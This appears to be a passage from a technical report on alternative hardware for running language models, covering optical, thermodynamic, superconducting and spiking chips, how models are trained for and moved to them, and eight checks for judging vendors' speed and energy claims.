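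The computer classified pictures of handwritten digits and clothes, and gave the same answer as a digital simulation for 99.8% of them. But before each picture reached the optics, a digital layer reduced it from 784 pixels to 16 numbers. That layer had 12,544 weights, 49 times as many as the optical part. The researchers also reached 4,096 weights by running 16 small networks one after another.

The projected efficiency of this computer, 500 trillion operations a second per watt, is over 100 times the figure Kalinin and colleagues give for the latest GPUs. The projection is for a machine with 25 modules and 100 million weights, and it assumes a model that repeats the same loop many times, whereas a standard language model uses each layer's weights only once per token.

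Optical attention is at an even earlier stage. Williams, Jin and Papp trained a small language model using a formula for how light behaves in a resonator, a device that traps light and lets it circulate. They then passed the model's attention inputs through a physical resonator. Patel and Singh judge that photonic computing is not yet ready for production use with frontier models.

### Chips that use noise to draw samples

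Noise causes errors in most analogue circuits, but thermodynamic chips use it to make random choices. A typical element flips between 0 and 1 at random, and its input x sets the probability of a 1, often as 1/(1 + e^(−x)). An input of 0 gives a 50% chance of a 1, and an input of 2 gives 88%. When many elements influence each other, the chip can sample from a complicated probability distribution by letting them fluctuate. A digital chip would have to generate and move large quantities of pseudo-random numbers to do the same.

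*Hardware Acceleration of Stochastic Neural Networks* describes memory cells that do this with magnetic tunnel junctions, tiny magnetic devices that switch partly at random. The design targets Ising problems and Bayesian inference, which estimates how uncertain an answer is. It can also perform ordinary multiplication by representing each number as the share of 1s in a random stream of bits, but precise results require long streams. The chip needs roughly 2,500 bits to represent a number near one half to within about 1%.

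A standard language model makes one random choice per token, when it picks the token according to a list of probabilities. Calculating those probabilities takes nearly all the computation, so faster sampling would barely change the model's speed. A thermodynamic chip could matter more for a model that generates its whole answer through repeated random sampling.

### The effect on time per token

If every weight stays on an analogue array, the formula for a fixed model, which has no term for reading weights, needs only small changes:

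time per token = layers × (array steps per layer × time per step + exchanges per layer × time per exchange + digital work per layer) + (cache bytes ÷ cache bandwidth)

The time per step includes converting signals to analogue form and back, and the other terms remain. Analogue attention could remove the separate cache read, but only for as much of the conversation as its cells can hold. An optical processor that can't hold the whole model still has to read the model's weights from memory, so the roofline model applies to it as before.

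Take Llama 3.1 8B, with four array steps in each of its 32 layers. If each step takes 100 nanoseconds, all 128 together take 12.8 microseconds. A model spread over a thousand chips would also have to exchange results within each layer. Four exchanges of 1 microsecond per layer would add 128 microseconds:

| Time per array step | Time per exchange | Total per token (microseconds) | Tokens per second |
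|---|---|---|---|
| 100 nanoseconds | 1 microsecond | 141 | 7,100 |
| 1 nanosecond | 1 microsecond | 128 | 7,800 |
| 100 nanoseconds | 0.1 microseconds | 26 | 39,000 |

Attention and other digital work would lower all three speeds. Still, making the multiplication a hundred times faster speeds up the system by only 10%, while making the exchanges ten times faster makes it more than five times as fast. Denser arrays would help in the same way, because the model would need fewer chips.

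Light may therefore be more useful for connecting chips than for multiplying. Lightmatter itself points out that moving data would limit efficiency even if computation used almost no energy, and it now concentrates on optical links. These links can carry far more data for less energy, but their effect on one user's speed depends on the delay of each exchange. An exchange takes about a microsecond today. Light takes only about 5 nanoseconds to cross a metre of fibre, and most of the delay comes from conversion, switching and software. An optical link therefore speeds up token generation only if it also shortens those steps.

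## Assess circuits with much faster clocks

Circuits with much faster clocks keep ordinary digital steps but make each one shorter, unlike analogue and optical circuits, which do a whole matrix multiplication in one step. Faster clocks would raise single-thread performance in its literal sense and break assumption 5, that clock rates stay near today's.

### What sets the length of a clock cycle

In each clock cycle, signals leave one set of registers (small stores that hold a value between ticks), pass through a chain of logic gates and settle in the next set of registers. Therefore

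shortest cycle = gates in the longest chain × delay per gate + wire delay + register delay

Suppose the longest chain has 20 gates that each take 10 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) to switch, and that wires and registers add 100 picoseconds. The cycle then takes 300 picoseconds, so the clock runs at about 3.3 GHz. Gates that switch twice as fast would cut the cycle to 200 picoseconds, making the clock only 1.5 times as fast.

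Heat usually caps the clock rate at a lower level. Switching power grows with the clock rate and with the square of the voltage, and faster switching tends to need a higher voltage. If the voltage has to rise in proportion to the clock rate, doubling the clock rate takes eight times the power. Since the end of Dennard scaling, designers have had no easy way to lower the voltage, and silicon processors have stayed at roughly 5 GHz or below.

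At much higher clock rates, distance matters too. Light travels 6 centimetres in one cycle at 5 GHz but only 3 millimetres at 100 GHz, and signals in wires are slower. At 100 GHz, a signal couldn't cross a large chip within one cycle.

### A fast core still waits for memory

*Potential and Limitation of High-Frequency Cores and Caches* (Pai, Nand and Lowe-Power, 2024) simulated how a faster clock would affect ordinary programs. The baseline was a cooled silicon processor with its core and caches at 4 GHz. The study raised the clock to 100 GHz, first for the core alone and then for the caches as well, and left the main memory unchanged. A program could therefore run at most 25 times faster.

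With only the core at 100 GHz, all but one of 18 large programs ran between 1.01 and 3.9 times as fast. When the caches were fast too, the speedups ranged from 1.18-fold to 24-fold. By Amdahl's law, a program that sped up 1.18-fold had spent only about 16% of its time on work that the faster clock could shorten. The programs that accessed main memory most often sped up least.

Even these results are optimistic. Pai and colleagues say that 100 GHz caches are not feasible, and their simulation leaves out the circuits that would connect such a core to slower parts. They conclude that very fast clocks suit specialised accelerators with little memory traffic better than general-purpose processors. Generating tokens on a GPU involves a lot of memory traffic, which is why the faster clock in Atmer and colleagues' simulation didn't shorten the time per token.

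### How superconducting logic switches

Superconducting circuits, which carry current without resistance at a few degrees above absolute zero, have the fastest clocks so far. Their switch is the Josephson junction, two superconductors separated by a thin barrier. When the current through the junction passes a critical value, the junction switches in less than a picosecond and releases a voltage pulse carrying one quantum of magnetic flux. The area of this pulse, its voltage multiplied by its duration, is always 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds, according to *Low Power Superconducting Microwave Applications and Microwave Microscopy*. A pulse that lasts 2 picoseconds is therefore about 1 millivolt high.

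In single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic, a pulse during a clock cycle means 1 and no pulse means 0. A junction uses about 10⁻¹⁹ joules (a ten-millionth of a picojoule) each time it switches.

SFQ and silicon clock rates are not directly comparable. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* (Kamal and Pedram, 2026) explains that almost every SFQ gate stores the pulses it receives and sends its result only at the next tick. A signal that passes through 20 silicon gates in one cycle would therefore need 20 cycles in SFQ logic. A new input can enter on every tick, but a calculation that needs its own previous result has to wait for that result to pass through the whole chain. The paper's first design had a counter in every neuron, and each counter had a feedback loop eight gates long. At 50 GHz, such a counter could update only 6.25 billion times a second, little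 better than ordinary silicon.

Designers can fill the waiting cycles with work from other threads. This raises throughput but doesn't make any single thread faster.

### Clock rates of small circuits and whole processors

Krylov, Edwards and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neuromorphic Networks with Superconducting Single Flux Quanta*, describe clock rates of tens to hundreds of gigahertz as routine for SFQ circuits. The highest rates are for very small circuits. HPCwire's *SCIENCE & ENGINEERING NEWS* (2000) reported flip-flops, which store a single bit, running at more than 750 GHz. Multipliers are slower, and those that Pai and colleagues list run at 11 to 52 GHz.

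Whole processors lose most of the advantage. Inoue (2026) gives the clock and actual speed of several Japanese designs, from which the last column follows:

| Processor | Clock (GHz) | Million instructions or operations per second | Clock cycles for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE1α (2003) | 15 | 167 | 90 |
| CORE1β (2006) | 25 | 1,400 | 18 |
| CORE100 (2015) | 100 | 800 | 125 |

The 100 GHz processor did less work per second than the 25 GHz one, and an ordinary 3 GHz processor that finishes one instruction per cycle does more than either. According to a post about this research on the blog of IEEE TCCA, a group of computer architects, the early 100 GHz designs mainly served to show the circuits' potential. They handled numbers one bit at a time, which kept wires short but made each operation slow, and their designers did not consider how memory would affect speed.

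Later processors may do more work per cycle. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026) cites an 8-bit processor from 2022 that ran at 57.2 GHz on 11.2 milliwatts. But to compare it with a silicon processor, a buyer would need its instructions per second, and preferably its running time on a real program.

A related technology, the adiabatic quantum-flux-parametron, aims to use even less energy. eeNews Europe's *First superconducting 4bit processor* reports that the complete 4-bit chip was demonstrated at only 100 kHz, while a separate chip with just the execution units reached 2.5 GHz.

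### Cooling, density and memory

Cooling doesn't slow a superconducting chip down, but it takes away much of the energy saving. In a 2005 comparison, Silver estimated that an SFQ chip performing 12 billion operations a second would use 2 milliwatts, plus 0.8 watts for cooling. A silicon chip of equal speed drew 80 watts, so cooling reduced the SFQ chip's advantage from 40,000-fold to 100-fold. Silicon has since become much more efficient. At an H100's peak efficiency for 16-bit numbers, 12 billion operations a second take about 9 milliwatts, far less than the 0.8 watts for cooling alone.

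Newer claims need the same correction for cooling. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) reports on a superconducting memory bit claimed to be a million times more energy-efficient than today's chips, before cooling. If cooling took 400 times the chip's own power, as in Silver's example, the advantage would fall to about 2,500 times. Snowcap Compute, which is developing superconducting AI chips, expects 25 times the performance per watt of the best current chips after cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). It planned a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and full systems later.

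Low density is a bigger problem for language models. In *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024) modelled a 30 GHz system from imec, a Belgian chip research centre. Imec's process would fit about 4 million junctions in a square millimetre, compared with 170 million transistors in 5-nanometre silicon. The 32 GHz processor in Inoue's presentation has 25,403 junctions on 22 square millimetres, a density over 3,000 times lower than imec's.

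Memory is even less dense. Imec's superconducting memory would hold 4 megabytes per square centimetre, so a model with 8 billion 4-bit weights would fill 1,000 square centimetres, about the area of two Cerebras wafers. Kundu and colleagues therefore keep the weights in ordinary DRAM chips cooled to 77 kelvin and connected to the processors at 4 kelvin. Reading from this DRAM takes 30 nanoseconds, or 900 cycles of the 30 GHz clock.

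Assumption 1, that weights come from separate memory, applies again here, and the results depend heavily on it. At the same clock speed, reading 200 tokens and writing 200 with Llama 3.1 405B for a batch of eight users took 8.8 seconds when each processor could read 0.5 TB a second from memory, and 0.52 seconds when it could read 32 TB a second.

The study's headline result for generating text is a speedup of 9 to 11 times over an equal number of H100s. This assumes each processor has a bandwidth of 16 TB a second, nearly five times an H100's, but the baseline connection provides only 0.47 TB a second. Nvidia's Rubin already reads 20.5 TB a second without this cooling. Anna Herr and Quentin Herr, two of the study's co-authors, later joined Snowcap's founding team.

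Kamal and Pedram avoid the memory problem by designing the model around the hardware. Their image generator represents numbers as random streams of bits, keeps its weights in the circuit and has no counters or feedback loops. It needs 21 gigabits a second from outside memory, compared with the 28,000 a conventional superconducting version would need, but it takes longer to generate each image. They have simulated and synthesised the circuit but not built it. Its smallest four-step version needs 2.8 million junctions, about 28 times as many as a fabricated superconducting neuromorphic chip they cite.

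A superconducting neural chip has now been measured, though on a much smaller task. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *First-of-a-Kind Super Intelligence Chips Successfully Analyze Fusion Plasmas* (2026) describes a chip, made by the company Great Sky, that classified anomalies and predicted disruptions in recorded data from a fusion experiment. It kept up with a million samples a second. This figure is its throughput, and it may take longer than a microsecond to answer each sample, since a pipelined chip can accept new samples before it finishes earlier ones. Great Sky will next work with imec to develop proof-of-concept chips that join superconducting and silicon circuits, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*.

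### Clock speed and thinking speed

In the 2024 blog post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil argued against the claim that AI systems think millions of times faster than humans. Some people draw that conclusion because the connections between neurons in the brain typically fire 1 to 100 times a second, while a GPU's clock ticks about a billion times.

The argument is that a GPU does nothing useful in a nanosecond. On an A100, reading from the nearest cache takes about 30 cycles, and reading from the next one takes 200 to 350. With other delays, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles. A multiplication that uses the hardware well takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 200 of these in sequence would then need 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second. Erdil equated this to about 20 words a second, compared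 with one for a fast typist.

Erdil was right that clock speed is a poor guide, but his figure of 50 tokens a second is out of date. Nvidia's demonstration on Groq hardware produced a token in 91 microseconds, less time than Erdil allowed for one efficient multiplication. At Erdil's rate of 0.4 words per token, OpenAI's 750 tokens a second on Cerebras wafers is 300 words a second, and the HC1's 16,960 tokens a second is nearly 6,800. Although typing speed is only a rough measure of human thought and the HC1 runs a small model, these systems already produce words hundreds or thousands of times faster than a person types, rather than twenty times faster.

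### One multiplier for every weight

A reader who works on AI accelerators replied that dedicated hardware could come much closer to the clock rate. The reader estimated that the brain, which has a separate physical connection for every signal path, runs at about 1 kilohertz. A chip could likewise have a separate multiply-and-add unit for every weight. At an H100's clock rate of 1.755 GHz, such a chip would run one to two million times as fast as the brain.

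An H100 has the equivalent of 282,000 such units, so a model with 175 billion weights would need the silicon of about 621,000 H100s. The reader calculated about 564,000 units and 310,000 H100s by starting from a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second, which applies only when the GPU can skip half the weights because they are zero. For ordinary matrices, the peak is 989.5 trillion, with each multiply-and-add counted as two operations.

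Erdil objected that a brain-sized system might need 10¹⁵ multipliers. By the reader's count, these would cover about 2 square kilometres. Light takes 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, so a clock shared by the whole system could tick only about 300,000 times a second. The corrected count gives an area of about 3.5 square kilometres, which a signal needs 6.3 microseconds to cross, so the limit falls to 160,000 ticks a second.

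The reader answered that large systems don't share one clock. Each group of chips could have its own clock and process one layer, with optical links between groups. The hardware would also be pipelined, so each multiplier would start on a new input as soon as it finished the previous one.

Separate clocks do shorten the forward pass. If a system with total area A has n layers, each in its own square region, a signal crosses n regions of width √(A ÷ n) during a forward pass, a total distance of √(n × A). For 100 layers on 3.5 square kilometres, the signal travels 19 kilometres, which takes 63 microseconds at the speed of light. With a single shared clock and one cycle per layer, the pass would take 630 microseconds. Erdil's 300 kHz limit therefore applies to the design with a shared clock, but distance still limits the time per token when the clocks are separate.

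Pipelining improves only throughput. With 100 layers and a single user, 99% of the multipliers would be idle at any moment. The reader accepted that slower systems with shared hardware make more economic sense.

The million-fold figure is also based on one cycle per layer. In a later example, the reader allowed ten cycles for each of 187 layers. At 1.755 GHz, the layers would take 1.07 microseconds, compared with 187 milliseconds at the brain's assumed 1 kilohertz, a 175,000-fold speedup. The reader calculated that a million-fold speedup would need a clock of 6 to 10 GHz.

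Both sides overestimated the silicon, because most of an H100 is not multipliers. Chips with fixed weights, covered earlier, provide better figures. The table applies the distance formula to 100 layers:

| Type of hardware | Area for 175 billion weights (square metres) | Light delay per token | Area for 10¹⁵ weights (square metres) | Light delay per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 silicon, corrected count | 620 | 0.8 microseconds | 3.5 million | 63 microseconds |
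| A fixed 4-bit multiplier per weight | 0.26 | 0.02 microseconds | 1,470 | 1.3 microseconds |
| Weights in the wiring | 0.02 | 0.005 microseconds | 110 | 0.35 microseconds |

The speed of light is a very distant limit for models of today's size. The HC1, probably the closest existing chip to the reader's proposal, takes 59 microseconds per token, while light could make the corresponding trip in about half a nanosecond. The chip completes roughly 540,000 layers a second, about 540 times the reader's figure for the brain. Counting four multiplications in each layer raises that ratio to about 2,200, still far below a million.

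A chip like the HC1 would probably gain more from a faster clock than a GPU would, because it doesn't spend time loading weights. But superconducting circuits are currently too large to suit it. Kundu and colleagues need about 8,000 junctions for one 16-bit multiply-and-add unit, so a unit for each of the HC1's 8 billion weights would cover 16 square metres even at imec's density. Lower-precision units would be smaller, but the HC1 fits the same number of weights on about 8 square centimetres.

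## Check that models can be trained for and moved to the new hardware

A chip can run trained models very well and still be useless for training them. The HC1 is the clearest example because its weights are fixed. Most buyers can train a model on GPUs and then move it to the new chip, but the model has to suit that chip, and producing one that does is difficult for spiking, analogue and optical hardware.

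### What training demands

During training, a language model predicts each token of a text, and software measures the error by comparing the predictions with the actual tokens. An algorithm called backpropagation then works backwards through the layers to calculate the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The software moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with new text.

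The hardware has to keep each layer's intermediate values until the backward pass uses them. In *SpikingBrain*, Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on texts of 128,000 tokens. They split each text between eight GPUs, ran 32 of these eight-GPU groups in parallel, and recalculated some intermediate values to save memory. The groups also had to combine their gradients before each update, and at 16 bits per value, the gradient for 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB.

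Weights need more precision as well, because a single update can be too small for the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing. Training software therefore usually keeps a 32-bit copy of each weight, and the popular Adam method adds two running averages per weight. With the 16-bit weight and its gradient, this comes to about 16 bytes per weight. A model with 8 billion weights occupies 4 GB when it runs at 4 bits per weight, but 128 GB during training. That would fill all the SRAM in Groq's 256-chip rack, leaving no room for intermediate values.

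Fast memory also helps less in training. All the tokens of a training text are available from the start, so arithmetic usually limits the speed, as in prefill. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (Saunders, Ren and He, 2026) uses the standard estimate that training takes six operations per weight for each token, compared with two for generation.

A memory device in an analogue array has a limited number of conductance levels, so rounding erases any update smaller than the gap between two levels. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* keeps the original weights fixed and trains low-rank adapters, adding up small updates until they are large enough to program. If the levels are 0.01 apart and each update is 0.001, the chip rewrites the device once every ten updates.

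### Converting a trained network to spikes

Converting an already trained model is the least resource-intensive way to get a spiking one. Conversion uses spikes in place of the numbers that pass between layers, usually through rate coding. Rate coding needs many time steps, which makes the network slow, according to *Large Language Models Inference Engines based on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025).

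Language models make this worse because a few of their values are far larger than the rest. Suppose most outputs lie between 0 and 2 but one is 60. If 15 spikes cover this range, each is worth 4, and nearly all the ordinary values round to zero. Chen, Song and Sun (2025), in *LAS*, give each neuron two parts, one for ordinary values and one for extreme ones. They also make each step's spike worth half the previous step's, so eight steps can represent 256 values, which would take 255 steps with equal spikes.

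A 16-step conversion of OPT-66B, an older open model from Meta with 66 billion weights, averaged 68.7% on seven language tests, compared with 68.5% for the original. But 16 steps are still a lot for a neuromorphic chip. In the earlier example, where an event used 10 picojoules and a multiplication used 0.5, a chip running 16 steps would save energy only if fewer than 0.3% of connections carried a spike in each step.

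Pan, Feng and colleagues built the largest SpikingBrain model, which has 76 billion weights, from a conventional model with 7 billion, partly by copying some of its layers into several sub-networks. They then trained it further on about 2% of the text that training from scratch would need. Its successor, described in *SpikingBrain2.0* (Pan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), has 5 billion weights. Converting the language model and a version that also accepts images took fewer than 7,000 GPU-hours. Coding the values as spikes lowered performance by only 0.69%.

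Both projects avoid spikes during training. On a GPU, each neuron outputs its spike count as a whole number in one step, and only a neuromorphic chip would unroll that count into separate spikes. The 2026 paper's 46.5% power saving over an 8-bit design comes from a simulated chip. Conversion can preserve a large model's quality, but the energy saving has yet to be measured on a physical chip.

### Training with surrogate gradients

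Spiking networks are hard to train directly because a neuron either spikes or doesn't, so a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its output unchanged. The slope of that output is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is infinite, and backpropagation can't use either value.

The usual solution, for which *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) is a standard reference, is to keep the hard threshold in the forward pass and pretend in the backward pass that the neuron responds smoothly. For a neuron with a threshold of 1 and a membrane potential of V, the pretended slope might be

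1 / (1 + (π(V − 1))²)

A neuron that just missed the threshold, with V at 0.9, gets a slope of 0.91, while one with V at 0 gets 0.09, so the first neuron receives a much stronger correction.

The method works, but it has a weak theoretical basis. According to *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024), surrogate gradients are generally not the true gradient of any substitute error, so following them is not guaranteed to reduce the error. Results can also depend heavily on the choice of smooth function. In one test in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), changing it lowered the average score from 65.7% to 40.4%. Time steps can also make training much slower. In the same paper, a model with standard spiking neurons took 121 hours to train on eight GPUs, while one with simplified neurons took 26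 hours and scored almost as well.

When training fails, the network's neurons typically fire all the time or not at all. A surrogate slope lets the error pass through a silent neuron to earlier layers. But *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the weights on the neuron's outgoing connections still don't change, because their updates depend on its spikes. In *NeuronSpark* (2026), Tang, Zhu and colleagues had both problems and fixed them by letting each neuron's threshold and leak vary with the current token. They then trained a model with 1.1 billion weights from scratch. A version of it running on an FPGA produced one token every 12 seconds.

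Saunders and colleagues trained spiking language models with up to 2.44 billion weights, probably the most of any trained this way. As they trained models on more text, the share of neurons firing rose towards 36%, far above the few per cent at which spikes save energy.

### Calculating gradients from spike times

Although a spike either happens or doesn't, its timing changes smoothly. If a neuron has no leak, its potential rises from 0 at a rate w, and its threshold is 1, then it fires at time 1/w. The slope of that time with respect to w is −1/w². When w is 0.5, the neuron fires at time 2 and the slope is −4. Raising w to 0.51 should therefore make it fire about 0.04 earlier, and the new firing time is about 1.96.

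In the Heidelberg doctoral thesis *Spiking Matters*, Göltz (2026) derives such formulas for leaky neurons in multilayer networks. Backpropagation can then use exact gradients and needs only the spike times. The first output neuron to fire determines the network's answer, so the answer can also come quickly. Göltz demonstrated this on the analogue chip BrainScaleS-2 and also trained the connection delays.

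The demonstrations are small classification tasks. One of them, the Yin-Yang dataset, is designed to be difficult despite being small, so it tests the method but gives little evidence of how the method would work for a language model. Silent neurons are a problem here too, because a neuron that never fires has no spike time, so the formula gives it no gradient.

### Training through a physical device

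Some hardware has no exact formula at all. Engineers can simulate the device, train the simulation and copy the settings over, but the real device always behaves slightly differently. Physics-aware training, which Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, introduced, uses the simulation only for the backward pass:

1. Feed the input and the current settings into the real device.
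2. Measure its output.
3. Compare the output with the correct answer.
4. Use a digital model of the device to estimate the gradient.
5. Adjust the settings and repeat.

Suppose a device multiplies its setting by 2.2, but its digital model multiplies by 2, and the correct output is 2. Training in simulation would choose a setting of 1, and the device would produce 2.2. Physics-aware training measures the device's output and finds the error of 0.2. The model's slope is slightly wrong but has the right sign, so training lowers the setting to about 0.91, where the device produces 2.

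Wright and colleagues sent laser pulses through a crystal five times in sequence to identify spoken vowels. The network had about 250 physical settings. The digital model was very good, but its small errors built up from layer to layer, so training in simulation reached only about 40% accuracy. Physics-aware training reached 93%. The team also trained a vibrating metal plate to recognise handwritten digits with 87% accuracy.

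Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) review the field in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*. Their largest case has 10,000 parameters, and they found no method that matched the scale and performance of ordinary backpropagation. The main obstacle is that a digital model of a large device is hard to build and slow to run. *Local learning for stable backpropagation-free neural network training towards physical learning* (2026) warns that errors in the digital model can still destabilise training in deep networks. In *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, Rager and Webster (2023) suggest physics-aware training for networks of tiny wires that assemble themselves, but engineers first need to learn how to model and control those networks.

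One alternative is to train each layer separately, as Wang, Wang and colleagues do in *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026). They adjust a layer so that its output keeps information about the correct answer and drops the rest, then measure that output on the chip and use it to train the next layer. On a memristor chip, this gave 96.3% accuracy on handwritten digits. A network trained entirely in simulation fell from 96.4% to 94.0% when they moved it to the chip. After one converter broke, accuracy dropped to 73.5%, and retraining the later layers brought it back above 90%.

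Moving a trained language model to an analogue array looks more promising than training it there. Karfakis and Gupta's rotation method needs no retraining, and in simulation it worked better on larger models. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights came within 4 percentage points of their digital accuracy, while those with 1 to 2 billion lost more accuracy.

### The hardware lottery

A spiking or analogue model may perform poorly because researchers developed it on GPUs. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase to describe cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

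Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but the processors of the time were bad at large matrix multiplications. The networks became successful only after researchers started using GPUs, which were designed for video games. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another group did the same with two processor cores and four GPUs. Hooker thinks specialised chips could now shut out other ideas in the same way. Capsule networks, an unusual design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and TPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models, where chips tuned for transformers could hold back diffusion models that might be better.

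An obvious reply is that transformers won because they keep improving with more data and computation. Hooker concedes that specialised hardware makes sense if future progress comes from enlarging today's networks, and that it is hard to test how an idea would have performed on different chips.

The study by Saunders and colleagues comes fairly close to such a test. They trained spiking models and transformers on the same data with the same number of operations, so GPU speed didn't affect the comparison. At 10¹⁹ operations, the best spiking model had an error of 3.06 and the best transformer 2.67, which means the spiking model typically gave the correct next token about a third less probability. If we interpolate between their results, a transformer needs about a fourteenth as much computation to reach 3.06. Spikes account for a factor of about four in this gap, and the rest comes from RWKV,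 the recurrent design that the spiking model uses instead of attention.

That supports the reply, since spiking models learned less from each operation. But the part of the gap due to spikes shrank from 0.34 to 0.23 as the budget grew about 30-fold. If it kept shrinking at that rate, it would disappear at around 10²² operations, a thousand times the largest budget in the comparison. The part due to RWKV stayed at about 0.16. Researchers have also spent years refining transformers, and comparing models at equal operation counts doesn't remove that advantage. The hardware lottery is a good reason to keep funding other designs, but it isn't evidence that a better one exists, so forecasts shouldn't assume one.

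### Whether coding agents make moving cheaper

Hooker notes that engineers often tune kernels so closely to one type of chip that the kernels run poorly on others, so a new chip needs new kernels before it can compete.

The SpikingBrain project had to adapt its kernels when it moved from Nvidia's software to GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX. Some kernels were in Triton, a language that works on several makes of GPU. The engineers adjusted how these kernels divided their work and used the cache, then compiled them with MetaX's compiler. For kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's own system, they redirected the function calls, found and rewrote slow operations, and substituted MetaX's libraries where they could. Training then ran stably for weeks on hundreds of GPUs. MetaX employees co-wrote the project's paper, and few buyers can count on that much help from a chip maker.

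AI coding agents, which carried out very large software ports in 2026, should be good at this kind of work. The old kernel supplies the correct output for any input, so an agent can check each attempt automatically and then try to make it faster. The agents in *ForgeMegakernel* have already beaten well-tuned software on an H100. On a new chip, though, agents would have less published code to learn from than on Nvidia's GPUs and more compiler faults to work around, so the saving would probably be smaller at first.

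Agents help most when the new chip does the same arithmetic as the old one, as Groq's, Cerebras's and MetaX's chips largely do. Moving a model to a spiking or analogue chip changes its answers, so an agent has to test the whole model's accuracy instead of just comparing outputs, and may have to retrain it. The computation for that can be cheap. At about $2 per GPU-hour, the conversions in *SpikingBrain2.0* would cost less than $14,000. Finding a method that works takes far more effort. Agents could speed that up by running many small experiments, but they would still need a chip large enough to hold the resulting model. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip takes two to three years and costs $30 million to $80 million.

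## Check how a speed or energy claim was measured

A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a chip will advertise its most favourable comparison. The numbers are usually true, but the test conditions can change a speedup tenfold or more. Readers can catch the most common problems with eight checks.

1. Is the figure a serial speed or a throughput? A buyer who skips this check may mistake the output of a whole system for the speed one person gets. The 249,960 tokens a second of the Hardwired-Neurons design work out to about 1,160 for each user.

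2. What were the batch size and context length? Both systems should give each user the same speed on prompts of the same length. A GPU with a single user looks very inefficient, and NorthPole's energy advantage over an H100 fell from 73-fold to ninefold once the GPU served 16 users. Short prompts hide the time a chip needs to read its KV cache.

3. Did both systems run the same model at the same precision? This catches speed that comes from having fewer bytes to read. Taalas's 73-fold lead over an H200 would shrink to about 14-fold if the GPU also used 4-bit weights.

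4. How old is the baseline chip, and how well did engineers tune it? If the GPU ran far below its roofline limit, the comparison partly measures poor software. Tuning can also flatter the new chip. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports on Frostbite, a processor design that did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a simple conventional core in tests before manufacture. On the 15 workloads without AI tuning, the lead was 3.83-fold.

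5. Does the power figure cover the whole system? Servers, fans, cooling and idle chips all use electricity. In the larger NorthPole system, the cards themselves drew less than half of the total.

6. Did anyone measure finished silicon? A simulation leaves out whatever delays and losses its designers didn't foresee. Estimates from a single Loihi 2 chip suggested 59 millijoules per token for a language model, and the real 24-chip system used 405.

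7. Did either system use speculative decoding? If only one did, the comparison credits its hardware with a gain from software that the other could run too.

8. Are the answers equally good? A chip can save time and energy by computing less accurately. The language model on Loihi 2 averaged 39.6% on tests where one of the GPU's models scored 51.1%.

The corrections overlap, so a buyer can't just multiply them. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit weights makes an A100 up to four times as fast for one user. With 156 users, the same change gains almost nothing if the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, because the arithmetic already takes as long as reading the 16-bit weights.

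### Peking University's memristor chip

Chik (2026) reported in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’* that a new chip could reconstruct complex brain surfaces in less than half a second. The underlying study is *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* by Cai, Tao and colleagues (2026).

A neural dynamical system combines a neural network with equations that describe how something changes over time. Such a system can reconstruct the surface of a brain from a scan by starting with a smooth closed surface and moving its points until they follow the brain's folds. The network determines how each point moves. After every step, the solver estimates the error and adjusts the length of the next step. The chip performs these calculations inside phase-change memory and uses the slow drift in conductance that causes errors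 in other analogue chips.

The study contains two comparisons:

| Baseline | Speedup | Reduction in power |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier chips for neural dynamical systems | 3.82 to 36.27 times | 11.75 to 24.73 times |
| Nvidia A100, whole task | 50.38 to 478.18 times | not given |

The speedup is a reduction in latency, so the claim passes the first check. The baseline is weaker, because the A100 is three generations older than Nvidia's Rubin, which has about ten times the memory bandwidth, and because GPUs are poorly suited to long chains of small steps. The chip runs at 50 MHz and uses nine pipeline stages for each step, according to Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026). If a stage takes one clock cycle, a step takes 180 nanoseconds. Erdil estimates that even the smallest matrix multiplication on an A100 takes 4.5 microseconds,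 or 25 times as long.

At both ends of the range, the speedup over the A100 is 13.2 times the speedup over earlier specialised chips. If the comparisons cover the same work, those earlier chips were already about 13 times as fast as the A100, and the new design added a further factor of 4 to 36. In that case, the smaller range better measures what the memristors contribute.

The A100 comparison also relies partly on simulation, because Cai and colleagues obtained the time for the whole task "through hardware measurements and simulations". Peking University says the chip did well on two standard accuracy measures, the average and the largest distance between the reconstructed surface and a reference, but gives no scores.

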